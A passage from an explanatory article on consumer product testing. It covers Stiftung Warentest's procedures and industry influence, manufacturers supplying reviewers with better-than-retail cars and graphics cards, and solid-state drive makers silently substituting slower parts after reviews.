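The consultation rules that BDI quotes normally allow at least four weeks for nominations and require the foundation to invite the chosen experts at least four weeks before they meet. About eight weeks therefore pass before the board discusses the draft, or four if the test is urgent. The final programme, the laboratory work and the manufacturers' comments follow, so a camera or phone may be close to replacement by the time its grade appears.

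In April 2001 the foundation introduced a procedure it calls Continuous Testing to deal with this. For fast-changing products, it appoints a standing expert board for up to two years instead of a new board for each test, and members also advise between meetings. The test programme covers the whole product group, and its criteria and weightings stay the same for as long as possible. When a new model comes out, the foundation can buy it and send it to the laboratory without repeating the consultation.

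The foundation now publishes results in online databases shortly after testing, without waiting for the next magazine. According to Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022), the foundation tests televisions and cameras immediately after launch. It shares many of these projects with foreign consumer organisations in the International Consumer Research and Testing network, and some cover more than 100 products a year. Sharing laboratory costs lets the partners test more models, and for many product groups they cover almost the entire relevant market.

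The foundation still has to wait until a product is in the shops, but Continuous Testing removes most of the delay that consultation would add to each new model.

Keeping the programme constant makes a camera from this spring comparable with one from last autumn, but a new feature may go untested until the programme changes. Because manufacturers know the methods for longer, they also have more time to design products that score well. This benefits buyers if the tests measure what they need, but otherwise manufacturers may spend money on improving scores that mean little to users. The industry body BDI tells its experts to take special care over the boundaries of the product group, the criteria and the weightings, because errors in these would last.

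### What a shop cannot supply

Since 2004 the foundation has also investigated how some of the products it tests are made, including working conditions and environmental protection. It cannot learn this by examining a product from a shop, so it relies on the companies' cooperation. The foundation sends a questionnaire, and outside experts check the answers at company headquarters and in factories. Sometimes reporters do research on site as well, or instead.

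Companies can refuse to take part. The foundation rates companies on a scale from "very strongly committed" to "modest beginnings", with a separate entry for those that refuse to answer and about which it has no other information. Publishing a refusal gives companies some reason to cooperate, since readers will probably suspect the worst, but the foundation still lacks the missing facts. In a 2023 investigation of toy suppliers, some companies disclosed nothing. The foundation keeps these findings separate from the product's quality grade, so neither secrecy nor cooperation affects a toy's grade.

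The foundation's advertising licences give it a partial check on changes made to a product after the purchase. Since 2013, companies have had to sign a contract and pay to advertise a good result with its logo. The foundation regularly retests products advertised this way to see whether their quality has changed, and aims to retest a number equal to about 10% of each year's new contracts. In 2022 there were 627 new contracts, and it retested 93 products. It found an unacceptable change in one, a service, and ended that contract. In 2021 it had found such changes in five products.

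These retests give companies that use the logo a reason not to cut quality after a good grade. They do not cover products sold without the logo, even though readers can still look up their old grades. The low number of violations is encouraging, but it may not apply to other products, because companies that expect a retest have more reason to be careful.

### Whether industry shapes the tests

Buying anonymously keeps manufacturers from choosing the samples, but not from influencing the test programme. If industry persuaded the foundation to use easier methods, the results would be misleading even with random samples. A whole industry may share an interest in lenient limits for harmful substances or in a short endurance test, and comparing brands would not reveal that the tests were too easy.

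The expert board has a say in many decisions that affect the result. Weightings are especially sensitive because they can change a ranking even when the measurements stay the same. The foundation uses German school grades, in which 1 is best, and calculates the overall grade as a weighted average. Suppose one washing machine scores 1.5 for cleaning and 3.0 for durability, while another scores 2.5 and 1.5. If cleaning counts for 70% and durability for 30%, the first machine gets the better grade, 1.95 against 2.20. If each counts for half, the second does, with 2.00 against 2.25. BDI itself points out that any choice of weightings is partly subjective, and that research has found wide differences in consumers' own weightings.

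For these meetings, BDI advises its experts to study the draft, consult colleagues, suggest products and laboratories, and insist on discussing the limits for harmful substances if the foundation plans to test for them. It also reminds them that the foundation expects objective advice and that representing interests is not their job. But in the same tips, BDI asks companies for support so that industry's representatives can present industry's position as effectively as possible. An expert may be able to do both, but the two tasks will sometimes conflict.

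The foundation defends this consultation by saying that it alone decides. It chooses the experts, chairs their meeting, settles the programme, selects the laboratory and awards the grades. If it departs from the board's majority view on a serious point, or from a relevant standard, it only has to record its reasons in notes to the programme. Consumer representatives and independent experts also sit on the board, so the majority view is not necessarily industry's.

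German courts have also given the foundation wide discretion. In 1975, in a case brought by the ski-binding manufacturer Marker, the Federal Court of Justice held that a test must be neutral, competent and objective, meaning that the tester must make a genuine effort to get the right result. Within those limits, testers have considerable freedom to choose methods and products and to decide how to present the results. The court ruled similarly in a 1987 case about a compost shredder, and BDI concludes that the foundation may demand more than a DIN standard requires. BDI tells companies that lawsuits are usually slow, expensive and unlikely to succeed. The rulings also give the foundation a legal reason to consult, because hearing experts and giving manufacturers advance notice help to show that it tried to be accurate and fair.

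This is a good answer to the charge that industry controls the tests, but it is less convincing against the charge that industry influences them. A tester who makes the final decision can still depend on the people who know most about the product. If the foundation overrules the board, it must explain why in writing, which makes disagreeing slightly harder than agreeing. The Advisory Council can also veto a project, so the foundation does not decide entirely alone, although industry has only a third of the council's seats and would need allies to win a majority vote.

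Licence income is another possible source of influence. A licence to use the foundation's logo cost between €10,300 and €59,300 in 2022, so that year's 627 contracts were worth at least €6.4 million, compared with an overall surplus of €2.5 million. A company can't buy a grade this way, since it pays only after the result is known, but the foundation has some interest in awarding good grades generally because it earns more when more products get grades worth advertising.

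In 2023 the foundation recommended only 24 of 110 breakfast cereals, and among exercise bikes it recommended just two, with reservations. These results suggest that industry has not made the foundation lenient, but they are weak evidence, because the tests might have been harsher still without industry's advice. The notes to the test programmes, which go to the board's members and to the manufacturers in the test, would be better evidence. A count over several years would show how often the foundation overrules its experts, and whether it more often does so to make a test stricter or easier.

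## Review units that differed from the ones on sale: cars and graphics cards

Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest accept expense and delay to prevent manufacturers from choosing the test sample. This precaution makes sense only if manufacturers who choose the sample sometimes supply better products than they sell to customers. Some have, although the evidence ranges in strength from a written confession to a rival's suspicion.

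A review unit can outperform a shop unit if the maker picked a good one off the production line, fitted a different part, tuned it for the test, serviced it just before the loan, or shipped it with faster default settings.

| Advantage | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different part | Pontiac GTO, 1964 | The man who arranged it confessed in 1998 |
| Different part | Ferrari 488 GTB, 2016 | Ferrari confirmed that it had fitted special tyres |
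| Tuning | Ferrari press cars before 2011 | A journalist alleged it and Ferrari denied it |
| Tuning or different tyres | Nissan GT-R, 2008 | Porsche alleged it and Nissan denied it |
| Maintenance | Cars that makers check before a loan | Magazines know about it and accept it |
| Default settings | MSI and Asus graphics cards, 2016 | A review site found it and both makers confirmed it |
| Selection | AMD Radeon R9 290X, 2013 | Reviewers suspected it and AMD denied it |

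Anyone can prove that a review car has the wrong engine by measuring it. Selection is much harder to prove, because nobody can tell from a single graphics card whether the maker picked it out of a hundred.

### The engine in the Pontiac GTO

In late 1963 Jim Wangers, who worked at Pontiac's advertising agency, persuaded the editor of the American magazine Car and Driver to test the new Pontiac GTO against the Ferrari GTO. According to Hagerty's *Jim Wangers' secretly-prepped '64 GTO from Car and Driver's cover is alive*, Wangers brought two Pontiacs to the Daytona speedway between Christmas and New Year. The magazine was to use a blue one for street driving, the road course and the skidpad, and a red one only for acceleration runs. No Ferrari was available, so the editors tested the Pontiacs alone.

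The largest engine a customer could order in a 1964 GTO was 389 cubic inches. Pontiac's engineers had replaced the one in the red car with a 421 from the larger Catalina, and changed the gearbox and rear axle to suit. The factory had also left out the sound insulation and seam sealer to save weight. Wangers ordered power steering, a power antenna and fancy hubcaps to make the car look like one from a dealer's stock. The editors timed it at 4.6 seconds from 0 to 60 mph and 11.8 seconds to 100 mph, and printed the second figure on the cover.

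Wangers kept the secret until he published his memoir, *Glory Days*, in 1998. "I did install a 421 H.O. Tri-Power engine", he wrote, as quoted in Old Cars Weekly's *Car of the Week*. Other evidence fits the confession. The car's production record includes Wangers's name and an instruction to the factory to delete all insulation. Milt Schornack, a mechanic at Royal Pontiac, the dealership that tuned the car, remembered colleagues keeping the hood shut or throwing a blanket over the engine. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Car and Driver Review* (2018) claims that both Pontiacs had 421 engines, but Wangers admitted only to the red one.

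Car and Driver did tell its readers that Royal Pontiac had tuned the cars. A buyer could presumably have paid the dealership for similar work, but could not have ordered a GTO with that engine.

Using the red car only for acceleration helped to hide the swap. If the editors had also timed the blue car, they could have compared the two, although the cars' different gearing would have explained part of the gap. If the magazine had bought the red car, it could have taken the engine apart, but Wangers took the car home after the test. The editors also had little reason to look for problems, because the story was a sensation. David E. Davis, the editor, later said that the test had changed everything for the magazine.

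### Ferrari's press cars

Ferrari also supplied magazines with two cars for a single test, one for straight-line figures and another for the track, according to the British journalist Chris Harris. He made the accusation in "How Ferrari Spins", an article for the website Jalopnik in early 2011. *McLaren, Porsche and Lamborghini won't comment on Ferrari's predicament* (2012) summarises his charges, which included that Ferrari adjusted its cars between timed runs, that customers' cars were slower than Ferrari's own, and that the company regularly intervened when journalists tried to borrow a customer's car. *Does Ferrari cheat at track tests* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Harris says magazines tolerated this because they were afraid of not being invited to drive the next Ferrari.

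Splitting the tests between the two cars would have misled readers even if both had matched the published specification. One car's set-up could have suited acceleration and the other's cornering, and the review would then have combined results that no single car could achieve.

A month later, Ferrari's communications director, Stefano Lai, told The Telegraph that the charges were untrue and that most Ferrari owners did not think such things important, according to Jalopnik's *How Ferrari Responds*. Owners who wrote to Jalopnik said they did care about tenths of a second and about how Ferrari had gained them. Jalopnik also said it had heard dozens of similar stories from other journalists, but it named none of them and was hardly neutral, having published the original article. Ferrari afterwards stopped lending Harris its cars, according to Carscoops.

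The British magazine evo independently supports Harris's account of Ferrari's presence at tests. In *Ferrari 488 GTB on track*, the magazine's tester recalls that a Ferrari used to arrive for a lap test with an articulated lorry full of engineers, laptops and assorted tyres, and with a target time set by one of Ferrari's own drivers. By the time he tested the 488 GTB, Ferrari was sending a smaller lorry, a few engineers and a few sets of tyres. He doesn't accuse anyone of altering a car, but a target time can give even an unaltered car an advantage, because it encourages the magazine to keep trying until the car matches it, while a rival's car may get only a couple of laps.

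The tyres on another 488 GTB are better documented. In 2017, when Autocar road-tested the McLaren 720S, one of its writers had his first chance to look closely at the figures for the Ferrari, which the magazine had tested the year before. The spreadsheet from the Ferrari's test day recorded Michelin Pilot Sport Cup 2 tyres, a track-biased type that Ferrari usually kept for its special models. He estimated that such tyres cut a couple of seconds from a lap of most circuits. When he rang Ferrari, the company readily confirmed that it had fitted them. It said it had prepared the car for track use because it knew Autocar would drive it on a track, and that it would recommend the same tyres to any customer doing so.

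That would be a fair answer if customers could have bought the car that way, but Car Throttle's *Autocar Has Shelved Its Ferrari 488 Performance Data* says that the factory would not supply those tyres. Car Throttle believed this was because of Ferrari's agreements with another tyre maker, Pirelli. An owner could presumably still have had them fitted elsewhere. The comparison with rival cars was unfair in any case, since Autocar had apparently tested those on their standard road tyres. The magazine kept the Ferrari's figures on record but decided never to use them for comparison again.

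Ferrari also told Autocar that all the big European magazines had used the same car for their performance tests that summer. Readers who saw similar times in several magazines might have mistaken them for independent confirmation.

The tyres show that Ferrari was willing to lend a car that differed from the standard one in a way that affected the figures, and saw nothing wrong with doing so. They don't prove Harris's earlier charges, which concerned other models and other kinds of preparation. His complaint may also apply to other manufacturers. Hooniverse replied to him that every manufacturer prepares its press cars and that Ferrari merely has more at stake, although McLaren, Porsche and Lamborghini denied doing so.

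### Honest preparation

Autocar is happy for a manufacturer to prepare a car before a test by making sure that it is in good working order and representative condition, because the magazine's tests are demanding.

One reason a press car may need work is wear from earlier borrowers. Journalists who practise standing starts and fast laps wear out clutches, brakes and tyres much faster than most owners do. In evo's test of the 488, the tyres performed best for only the first lap or two, and the magazine expected to destroy at least one set making the video. Royal Pontiac put a fresh engine into the red GTO after its trip to Daytona. A magazine that received a car after such use, with no work done on it, would publish worse figures than a new car would produce. Replacing the worn parts makes the car more representative. Similarly, Consumer Reports has its mechanics correct the wheel alignment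 of cars it has bought.

Preparing a test car is fair as long as it returns the car to the condition in which customers receive it. A manufacturer can fairly replace worn tyres with new ones of the standard type, but not with track tyres. Careful adjustment is harder to judge. Another magazine, Car Life, tested a GTO in 1964 that Pontiac's engineers had "checked out" before lending it. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Car Life Road Test* suggests that this car had the standard engine, very well tuned. A car with every adjustment set to the best value the factory allows is still within specification, but hardly any customer will get one as good.

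The simplest safeguard is for the maker to list the work it has done on a review unit and for the magazine to print the list. This only works if someone at the magazine reads the list first. Autocar had a written record of the Ferrari's tyres for about a year before anyone there noticed.

### Porsche buys a Nissan GT-R

A tester who buys a car need not worry about how the maker prepared it, but buying one did not settle a 2008 argument between Porsche and Nissan. That April, Nissan announced that its GT-R had lapped the Nürburgring, a long German circuit that makers use to advertise sports cars, in 7 minutes 29 seconds. Porsche bought a GT-R in the United States and took it to the circuit. August Achleitner, who was in charge of the Porsche 911, told GoAuto (2008) that Porsche could manage only 7:54 in it.

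Porsche also ran two of its own cars within two hours of the Nissan, in the same conditions. Motor Authority's *Porsche accuses Nissan of falsifying GT-R Nurburgring lap times* gives 7:38 for the 911 Turbo and 7:34 for the 911 GT2. Achleitner concluded that Nissan's car could not have been a regular production model. According to *Porsche and Nissan in tussle over GT-R lap times* (2008), he suspected semi-slick racing-style tyres and thought the slower GT-R time made more sense because the car was about 20 kilograms heavier than the 911 Turbo.

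Nissan replied that it had used a production car on the standard Dunlop tyres, with the former Formula One driver Toshio Suzuki at the wheel. PistonHeads' *The ever-controversial GT-R* reported that Nissan also offered to help any car maker that wanted to understand "the full capabilities of the GT-R", and mentioned its driving courses.

The jibe was partly fair. Porsche's driver was one of its chassis engineers, not its regular tester, the former rally champion Walter Röhrl. The 25-second gap, 5.6% of Nissan's time, could have come from the car or the tyres, but also from the driver, his practice in the GT-R, or changes in the track between April and September. Porsche's three laps on one day removed most of the effect of the weather from the comparison between the GT-R and the 911s, but not from the comparison with Nissan's lap five months earlier. Even the comparison with the 911s was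 uneven, because the engineer presumably knew Porsche's cars better, and Porsche had bought only the Nissan at retail.

To support its accusation, Porsche would have needed the same driver to lap Nissan's record car and a retail GT-R on the same day. Nobody ran that test as part of the exchange, so Porsche's accusation remained unproven. Nissan's denial was not independently checked either.

### The Radeon R9 290X

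Graphics cards, which draw the images in computer games, are easier to compare because a reviewer can run the same game sequence on each. In 2013 the chip maker AMD launched the Radeon R9 290X. Sellers advertised its chip as running at 1,000 MHz, but AMD's PowerTune technology slowed it to as little as 727 MHz whenever it reached a limit on temperature, power or fan speed. A card with better cooling could therefore be faster than another with an identical chip.

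The review site Tom's Hardware praised a $550 Radeon R9 290X that AMD had supplied. It then bought another 290X from the online shop Newegg, which was about 20% slower than AMD's sample in many tests. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Radeon R9 290 Review* called the first card "a stallion" and the second "a dud". AMD's review unit of a cheaper model, the $400 R9 290, usually beat the shop-bought 290X.

AMD insisted that something was wrong with the shop card, so Tom's Hardware investigated further. For *The Cause Of And Fix For Radeon R9 290X And 290 Inconsistency*, it ran the game Battlefield 4 on AMD's card and on retail cards from Sapphire and Asus. It then repeated the runs with a new driver (the software that controls the card) that AMD had released in response.

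| Card | Fan speed at first | Average clock at first | Average clock with the new driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's review unit | about 2,050 rpm | 917 MHz | 944 MHz |
| Sapphire, retail | just under 1,950 rpm | 809 MHz | 906 MHz |
| Asus, retail | about 1,850 rpm | 727 MHz | 863 MHz |

At first the review unit produced 18% more frames per second than the Asus card and 9% more than the Sapphire, largely because of how the cards controlled their fans. In the quiet mode that the site used, the original driver limited the fan to 40% of its maximum voltage rather than to a particular speed. The same voltage turned some fans faster than others, and small differences in fan speed had large effects on clock speed. AMD said the fan should have been turning at 2,200 rpm, plus or minus 300 rpm, which put the Asus card outside the tolerance.

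The new driver set a target fan speed of 2,200 rpm for every card. The gap between the fastest and slowest clocks fell from 190 to 81 MHz, and the gap in frame rates fell to 6%. Tom's Hardware got an even clearer result with the cheaper R9 290, for which the review unit had averaged 939 MHz and a retail card 726. When the site manually raised the retail card's fan to the review unit's speed, its clock rose to 891 MHz, so fan speed accounted for about three-quarters of the difference. With the new driver, the retail card came within 3.5% of the review unit's frame rate, in line with what AMD had originally told reviewers to expect.

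PC Perspective's *Catalyst 13.11 V9.2* (2013) questioned AMD's explanation. It said that fans turning 16% slower than intended pointed to either dramatic variation in the hardware or a lack of quality control, and suggested that AMD had raised the target fan speed to compensate for its worst chips. PC Perspective's own review unit seemed to be a best-case card. The new target was also faster than the fan on Tom's Hardware's review unit had been turning, so the driver brought retail cards closer to the performance that buyers had read about but made them noisier than that unit.

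The cards also differed in firmware, the software stored on the card itself. In Legit Reviews' *AMD Radeon R9 290X Press Sample Versus Retail* (2013), the review unit averaged 73.6 frames per second and a retail card 65.5. When the site copied the review unit's firmware to the retail card, the retail card reached 72.5, within 1.5% of the review unit. Copying firmware doesn't change the fan or the chip, so variation between fans alone could not explain the gap. AMD may have had an innocent reason for the difference, such as a late revision before the cards went on sale, but a buyer who read a review of that unit would have expected about 12% more speed than the retail card delivered.

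This evidence doesn't show that AMD picked out its best chips for reviewers, and Tyson reported that AMD denied doing so. PC Perspective's *Just a reminder of the state of Hawaii* (2014) reports that the hardware site HardOCP compared two review units with two retail cards and concluded that any 290X could differ from any other, whoever had supplied it. Tom's Hardware also found that on a morning when the laboratory was two or three degrees Celsius cooler than usual, the Sapphire card ran almost as well as the review unit did at the normal temperature.

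Luck could also have put the review units ahead. Tom's Hardware's review 290X was the fastest of three cards, and its review R9 290 and Legit Reviews' review card were each the faster of two. If AMD had sent out cards at random, its cards would have come first in all three comparisons about one time in 12. That is only weak evidence that AMD chose faster cards, because reviewers who bought a card and found no gap had less reason to publish. When AMD first replied to Tom's Hardware, it said it knew of no other outlet with similar results.

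### MSI and Asus ship a faster default

In the next case, review units differed much less from retail ones, and the evidence was much stronger. MSI and Asus make graphics cards around Nvidia's chips and compete on small differences in speed, noise and price. In June 2016, TechPowerUp's *MSI and ASUS Send VGA Review Samples with Higher Clocks* reported that both firms had been sending reviewers cards with faster default settings than those sold to customers. KitGuru's *Asus speaks out on 'modified' GTX 1080 press sample accusations* credits the reviewer Damien Triolet with the discovery.

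MSI's GTX 1080 Gaming X had Silent, Gaming and OC (overclocked) modes. Retail cards started in Gaming mode, with a base clock of 1,683 MHz and a boost clock of 1,822 MHz. TechPowerUp's review unit started in OC mode, at 1,708 and 1,847 MHz, which made both clocks 25 MHz, or about 1.5%, faster. When TechPowerUp copied the firmware from a retail card to its review unit, the clocks changed to match the retail card's exactly. This ruled out random variation between chips, which a firmware change would not remove.

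TechPowerUp went back through its old reviews and found that MSI had been doing this for years, though not with every card. HEXUS traced the practice back to Nvidia's GeForce 600 series. Asus seemed to have started more recently, and TechPowerUp guessed that it did so because its competitor had.

Both makers confirmed the difference. Asus said it switched on OC mode "to save media time and effort", since reviewers mostly wanted to know a card's maximum performance. MSI said reviewers often didn't install its software, so it had set the cards to show what that software could do. Both pointed out that the hardware was identical and that customers could select the faster mode themselves.

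This defence is reasonable for customers who install the software, since they lose nothing. But TechPowerUp asked why only reviewers got OC mode by default if MSI meant people to use the card that way. Asus described Gaming mode as the best balance between performance and silence, and MSI said that it gave the best performance for the power used. These statements suggest that both firms thought the slower mode suited their customers better, even though they sent reviewers cards set to the faster one.

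A difference of about 1% is too small to notice in a game, but it can decide which of two cards with the same Nvidia chip ranks higher in a chart. A maker that left its review units in the normal mode would rank below one that set them to a faster mode, so the practice could easily spread.

MSI soon offered customers new firmware that made OC mode the default. TechPowerUp's *MSI Issues "OC Mode by Default" BIOSes* (2016) dismissed this as a farcical workaround, because it helped only people confident enough to replace a card's firmware and MSI had not said whether future cards would ship in OC mode.

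### Proving that a maker picked the best unit

TechPowerUp needed only one review card and one retail card because it was looking for a difference in settings, which are the same on every card with the same firmware. Comparing one review car with one retail car can likewise reveal a different engine or tyre. It is harder to prove that a manufacturer picked its best unit for review, because that unit has the same design and parts as the others.

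A fair comparison of review and retail units has to start with both as they come out of the box, since that is how buyers get the product. The tester should then repeat the test with the same firmware, driver, fan speed and room temperature to see how much of the difference in performance remains. On the R9 290, fan speed explained most of the difference. Any remaining difference could come from the manufacturer choosing better samples or from ordinary variation between units, and the tester can tell which only by testing several units.

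Suppose there is no real difference between review units and shop units. If a tester has *a* review units and *r* shop units, the chance that every review unit beats every shop unit is

$$\frac{a!\,r!}{(a+r)!}$$

| Review units | Shop units | Chance that luck puts every review unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 17% |
| 2 | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 | 19 | 5% |

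HardOCP compared only two review units with two retail units, which could not have proved much either way. Even if both review units had outperformed both retail units, that result would occur by chance one time in six.

The ranking ignores the size of the gap, which also carries information. If the *r* shop units have an average *m* and a standard deviation *s*, and the review unit scores *x*, the tester can calculate

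$$t = \frac{x-m}{s\sqrt{1+1/r}}$$

A larger *t* makes luck a less likely explanation. In Tom's Hardware's first run, the two shop cards averaged 768 MHz with a standard deviation of 58, and the review unit reached 917, which gives a *t* of 2.1. The review unit's lead of 149 MHz is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shop cards differed from each other by 82 MHz and there were only two of them to estimate the spread from. If clock speeds follow a bell curve, an ordinary card would do at least that well about one time in seven. Had five shop cards shown the same average and spread, the figure would have been about one in 25.

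Buying more shop units helps only up to a point. Even if a tester knew exactly how much ordinary units vary, one review unit that the maker had picked as the best of ten would be only weak evidence of selection, since roughly one ordinary unit in 16 is as good. Three review units that good would be much stronger evidence, because three random units would all be that good only about once in 4,000 times.

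Review sites could get those extra units by pooling the ones they have already received, which would take time but cost only postage. They would need to check the serial numbers first, because a maker may send the same unit to everybody, as Ferrari did with its 488. Before accusing a maker of picking its best cards for reviewers, they would also have to rule out a good early batch, because the maker may have sent the first cards off the line without testing and ranking them. Only the maker's records, or a confession like Wangers's, could show which happened.

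## Solid-state drives whose parts changed after the reviews

In silent component substitution, a manufacturer changes a product's parts after the reviews appear, without announcing it. The review unit can therefore be typical of those on sale at the time, unlike MSI's and Asus's review cards, which already differed from the ones in shops. Several makers of solid-state drives, which store a computer's files on memory chips, have substituted parts this way. Some of the drives with the new parts wrote large files at a fraction of the original speed.

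### What the parts do

A solid-state drive contains flash memory chips, which hold the data, and a controller, a small processor that runs them. Each flash cell stores an electric charge, and the number of charge levels the chip can distinguish determines how many bits fit in the cell. Storing one bit takes two levels. Triple-level cell (TLC) flash stores three bits using eight levels, and quad-level cell (QLC) flash stores four bits using 16. QLC is cheaper than TLC because a drive needs a quarter fewer cells for the same capacity. But its charge levels are closer together, which makes reading and writing slower and shortens the life of the cells, as PC Gamer's *SK Hynix's unique way of chopping cells in two* explains.

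Drives hide the slow writing with a cache. They first write incoming data at one bit per cell, which is fast, and move it into denser storage later. According to All About Circuits, most QLC drives rely on such a cache. The drive slows to the flash's own speed only when the cache is full. If the cache holds *C* gigabytes, and the drive writes at speed *f* while there is room and *s* afterwards, then writing *W* gigabytes (more than *C*) takes

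$$t = \frac{C}{f} + \frac{W-C}{s}$$

Makers usually advertise *f*. They can therefore fit flash with a much lower *s* and still meet the speeds on the box.

### The Adata XPG SX8200 Pro

Adata buys its controllers from other companies. Its XPG SX8200 Pro came out in 2018 and topped Tom's Hardware's list of best drives for more than a year. In October 2020, the review site ServeTheHome and buyers on Reddit noticed that some new drives had a different controller, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adata Switches to Slower Controller, NAND on SX8200 Pro*. Tom's Hardware then asked Adata for a current one-terabyte drive, bought another at retail, and compared both with its launch sample in *Not-So-Solid State*. All three had the same name, model number and sticker.

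| | Launch sample | Later drive from Adata | Later drive bought at retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | SM2262ENG, 650 MHz | SM2262G, 575 MHz | SM2262G, 575 MHz |
| Flash (all TLC) | IMFT, 64-layer | Micron, 96-layer | Samsung, 64-layer |
| Transfers per second between flash and controller | 650 million | 650 million | 525 million |
| Fast cache | 160 GB | 160 GB | about 12 GB |
| Copying files | | 11–12% slower | up to 36–41% slower |

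The two later drives had the same controller running at the same speed, so most of the retail drive's loss of performance must have come from its flash, its small cache or its firmware. The launch sample's controller also ran a little fast for the model, since those in the other sizes Tom's Hardware had ran at 625 MHz.

How much a buyer would notice depends on how they use the drive. A game loaded only about 3% more slowly, but the score in a test of heavy use fell by as much as 35%. The retail drive also had some advantages. Its small cache emptied within seconds, while the larger caches could take hours or days, and its lowest sustained write speed was higher than the launch sample's.

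Adata said Silicon Motion, which makes both controllers, had designed the SM2262G for customers who cared about durability, and that the switch would make the drives last longer. Adata did not guarantee a particular controller or brand of flash, only that every drive would "perform to spec within the regular variations". Silicon Motion said the two controllers performed equally well.

The durability claim could be true, because slower clocks and a smaller cache may reduce wear, but Adata changed neither the warranty nor the endurance rating. The guarantee is harder to accept. Adata rated the drive at up to 3,500 MB/s for reading and 3,000 MB/s for writing, and the retail drive reached neither speed. Adata also claimed up to 390,000 random reads and 380,000 random writes a second. The launch sample exceeded 400,000, but neither later drive exceeded 350,000. These are all "up to" ratings, however,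 so a slower drive doesn't strictly contradict them.

At least two more versions existed. Tom's Hardware's *Adata Switches NAND on XPG SX8200 Pro SSD Again, Affecting Performance* describes a Reddit user who bought three two-terabyte drives from one shop at different times, under the same product number, and received a combination of parts that the site had not seen before. He also measured lower speeds, but Tom's Hardware withdrew his results after Adata pointed out that he had compared the new drive, connected through the motherboard's chipset, with an original drive connected directly to the processor.

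TechPowerUp's *ADATA Explains Changes with XPG SX8200 Pro SSD* (2021) reports Adata's account that it shipped the slower versions tested above during 2020, then in December resumed supplying the US market with the launch combination of parts in the one- and two-terabyte sizes. A tester who bought a drive in early 2021 to check for changes could have received the launch parts and concluded that they had never changed.

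### The Crucial P2

Crucial, a brand of the flash maker Micron, kept the controller in its budget P2 drive but replaced the TLC flash with QLC. Tom's Hardware's *Unsavory Flash Swap* compared the two 500 GB versions in 2021.

| | Original P2 (TLC) | Later P2 (QLC) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cache | 24 GB | about 135 GB |
| Writing while the cache has room | 1,850 MB/s | 1,160 MB/s |
| Writing once the cache is full | about 450 MB/s | 40 MB/s |

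By the formula above, the QLC drive would finish some large writes sooner than the TLC drive, as long as it is empty. Writing 100 GB would take the TLC drive about three minutes and the QLC drive a minute and a half, because its larger cache could hold all the data. But writing 200 GB would take the TLC drive just under seven minutes and the QLC drive 29. The two would take the same time to write about 141 GB.

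A drive that already holds data has less room for its cache. A cell used as cache holds one bit instead of four, so a 135 GB cache takes up about 540 GB of QLC storage, or nearly the whole drive. When Tom's Hardware half-filled the drives and copied a 50 GB folder, the QLC version ran at 98 MB/s, about a quarter of the original's speed. It also read large files half as fast as the original. In a test of light use, though, it scored only a few points lower, so many owners would not notice the change.

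Buyers could hardly tell the versions apart before paying. Tom's Hardware found that the new version had a British conformity mark on its box and a new firmware number. It also had two fewer memory chips, but the label covered the empty space.

Crucial answered that the P2 still met its specification, which had allowed for QLC since launch. The figures support this, since Crucial had rated the 500 GB drive at up to 940 MB/s for writing and the QLC version exceeded that until its cache was full. But the answer also means that Crucial had already planned for slower flash when it sent reviewers a TLC drive that wrote at over 1,800 MB/s, and could have warned them then. The rating was also of little use for judging long writes, where the QLC drive lost the most speed.

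Tom's Hardware had noticed at launch that the P2 was much faster than its specification and suspected that something was wrong. Other reviewers could treat such a gap as a warning, because a maker that specifies half its drive's actual speed can later switch to much slower parts and still meet the specification.

### Why makers change parts

Kingston similarly changed the flash memory in its SSDNow V300 years earlier. Vättö (2014), in *An Update to Kingston SSDNow V300*, reported that drives with newer firmware read data up to 300 MB/s more slowly in owners' tests. Kingston told Gamers Nexus that it had made the change to keep the price down. The original Toshiba flash had become scarce or too expensive.

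PC Perspective (2014) partly defended Kingston, because the company had never specified the type of flash and the price of the 120 GB model had halved since launch. It called the change "a slightly shady product refresh", not a deliberate deception. A slower drive at half the price may be a good buy, but buyers can judge that only if they know the drive is slower.

Companies that make neither flash nor controllers are the most exposed to shortages, because they have to build drives from whatever they can buy. Parts also go out of production. Adata said that 64-layer flash had become hard for any brand to source. Even Samsung, which makes its own parts, ran short of controllers in 2021 after its Texas factories stopped work. Crucial could save money more simply, by using QLC flash, which let it use fewer chips. A shortage can explain why a maker changed the parts but not why it kept the old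 name, which lets it go on benefiting from the old reviews.

The pressure to change parts has returned because AI data centres are taking much of the world's flash. Prices had risen 220% one year into the shortage, according to Warwick (2026) in *State of play*. Computer makers are buying complete drives from third parties because they can't get enough flash directly, according to Shilov (2026) in *'The retail SSD market has almost disappeared,' says Silicon Motion exec*. The move to QLC is also speeding up. The research firm IDC expects QLC's share of the consumer market to rise from 22% in 2025 to 61% in 2027, as cited by Lilly in *SK Hynix Starts Shipping 321-Layer QLC Client SSDs*.

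In this shortage, drives have also varied inside laptops. Morales (2026), in *Chinese YMTC SSDs make their way into retail Lenovo laptops*, reported that a reviewer had found a drive from the Chinese flash maker YMTC in a Lenovo ThinkBook 14 and rated it below average for an office laptop. According to *Your new laptop might have an SSD brand you've never heard of* (2026), the same laptop can contain quite different drives depending on region and configuration, and the specifications make it hard to tell which. Lenovo may have used several suppliers from the start rather than switching drives after launch. Either way, a buyer can't be sure of getting the drive that was reviewed.

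### Changes that makers disclosed

Some makers have changed parts openly, and some new parts were better. Samsung gave its 850 EVO newer flash that made it faster and more efficient, and sent the new version to reviewers. Crucial moved its MX500 to better flash when production of the old type ended. When it put QLC flash into the BX500, it used new product numbers and slightly different capacities. After the V300, Kingston seems to have renamed a drive whenever it changed the parts, even for an improvement, as when the KC2000 became the faster KC2500. Maruccia reports in *Kioxia says its new QLC SSDs can match TLC performance* that Kioxia introduced its first QLC drives in 2026 as a separate series, the EG7.

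Samsung's 970 EVO Plus is a less clear-cut case. In 2021 Samsung gave it a new controller, along with a new part number, box and data sheet. Tom's Hardware's *Yes, Samsung Is Swapping SSD Parts Too* summarises a Chinese YouTuber's tests of both versions. The cache grew from 42 to 115 GB, and the write speed within it rose from 1,750 to 2,500 MB/s, but the speed once the cache was full fell from 1,500 to 800 MB/s. At these speeds, writing 154 GB should take 99 seconds on the old drive and 95 on the new one. When the YouTuber copied a video file of that size, the new drive finished very slightly sooner. The old drive should be faster for files above about 160 GB.

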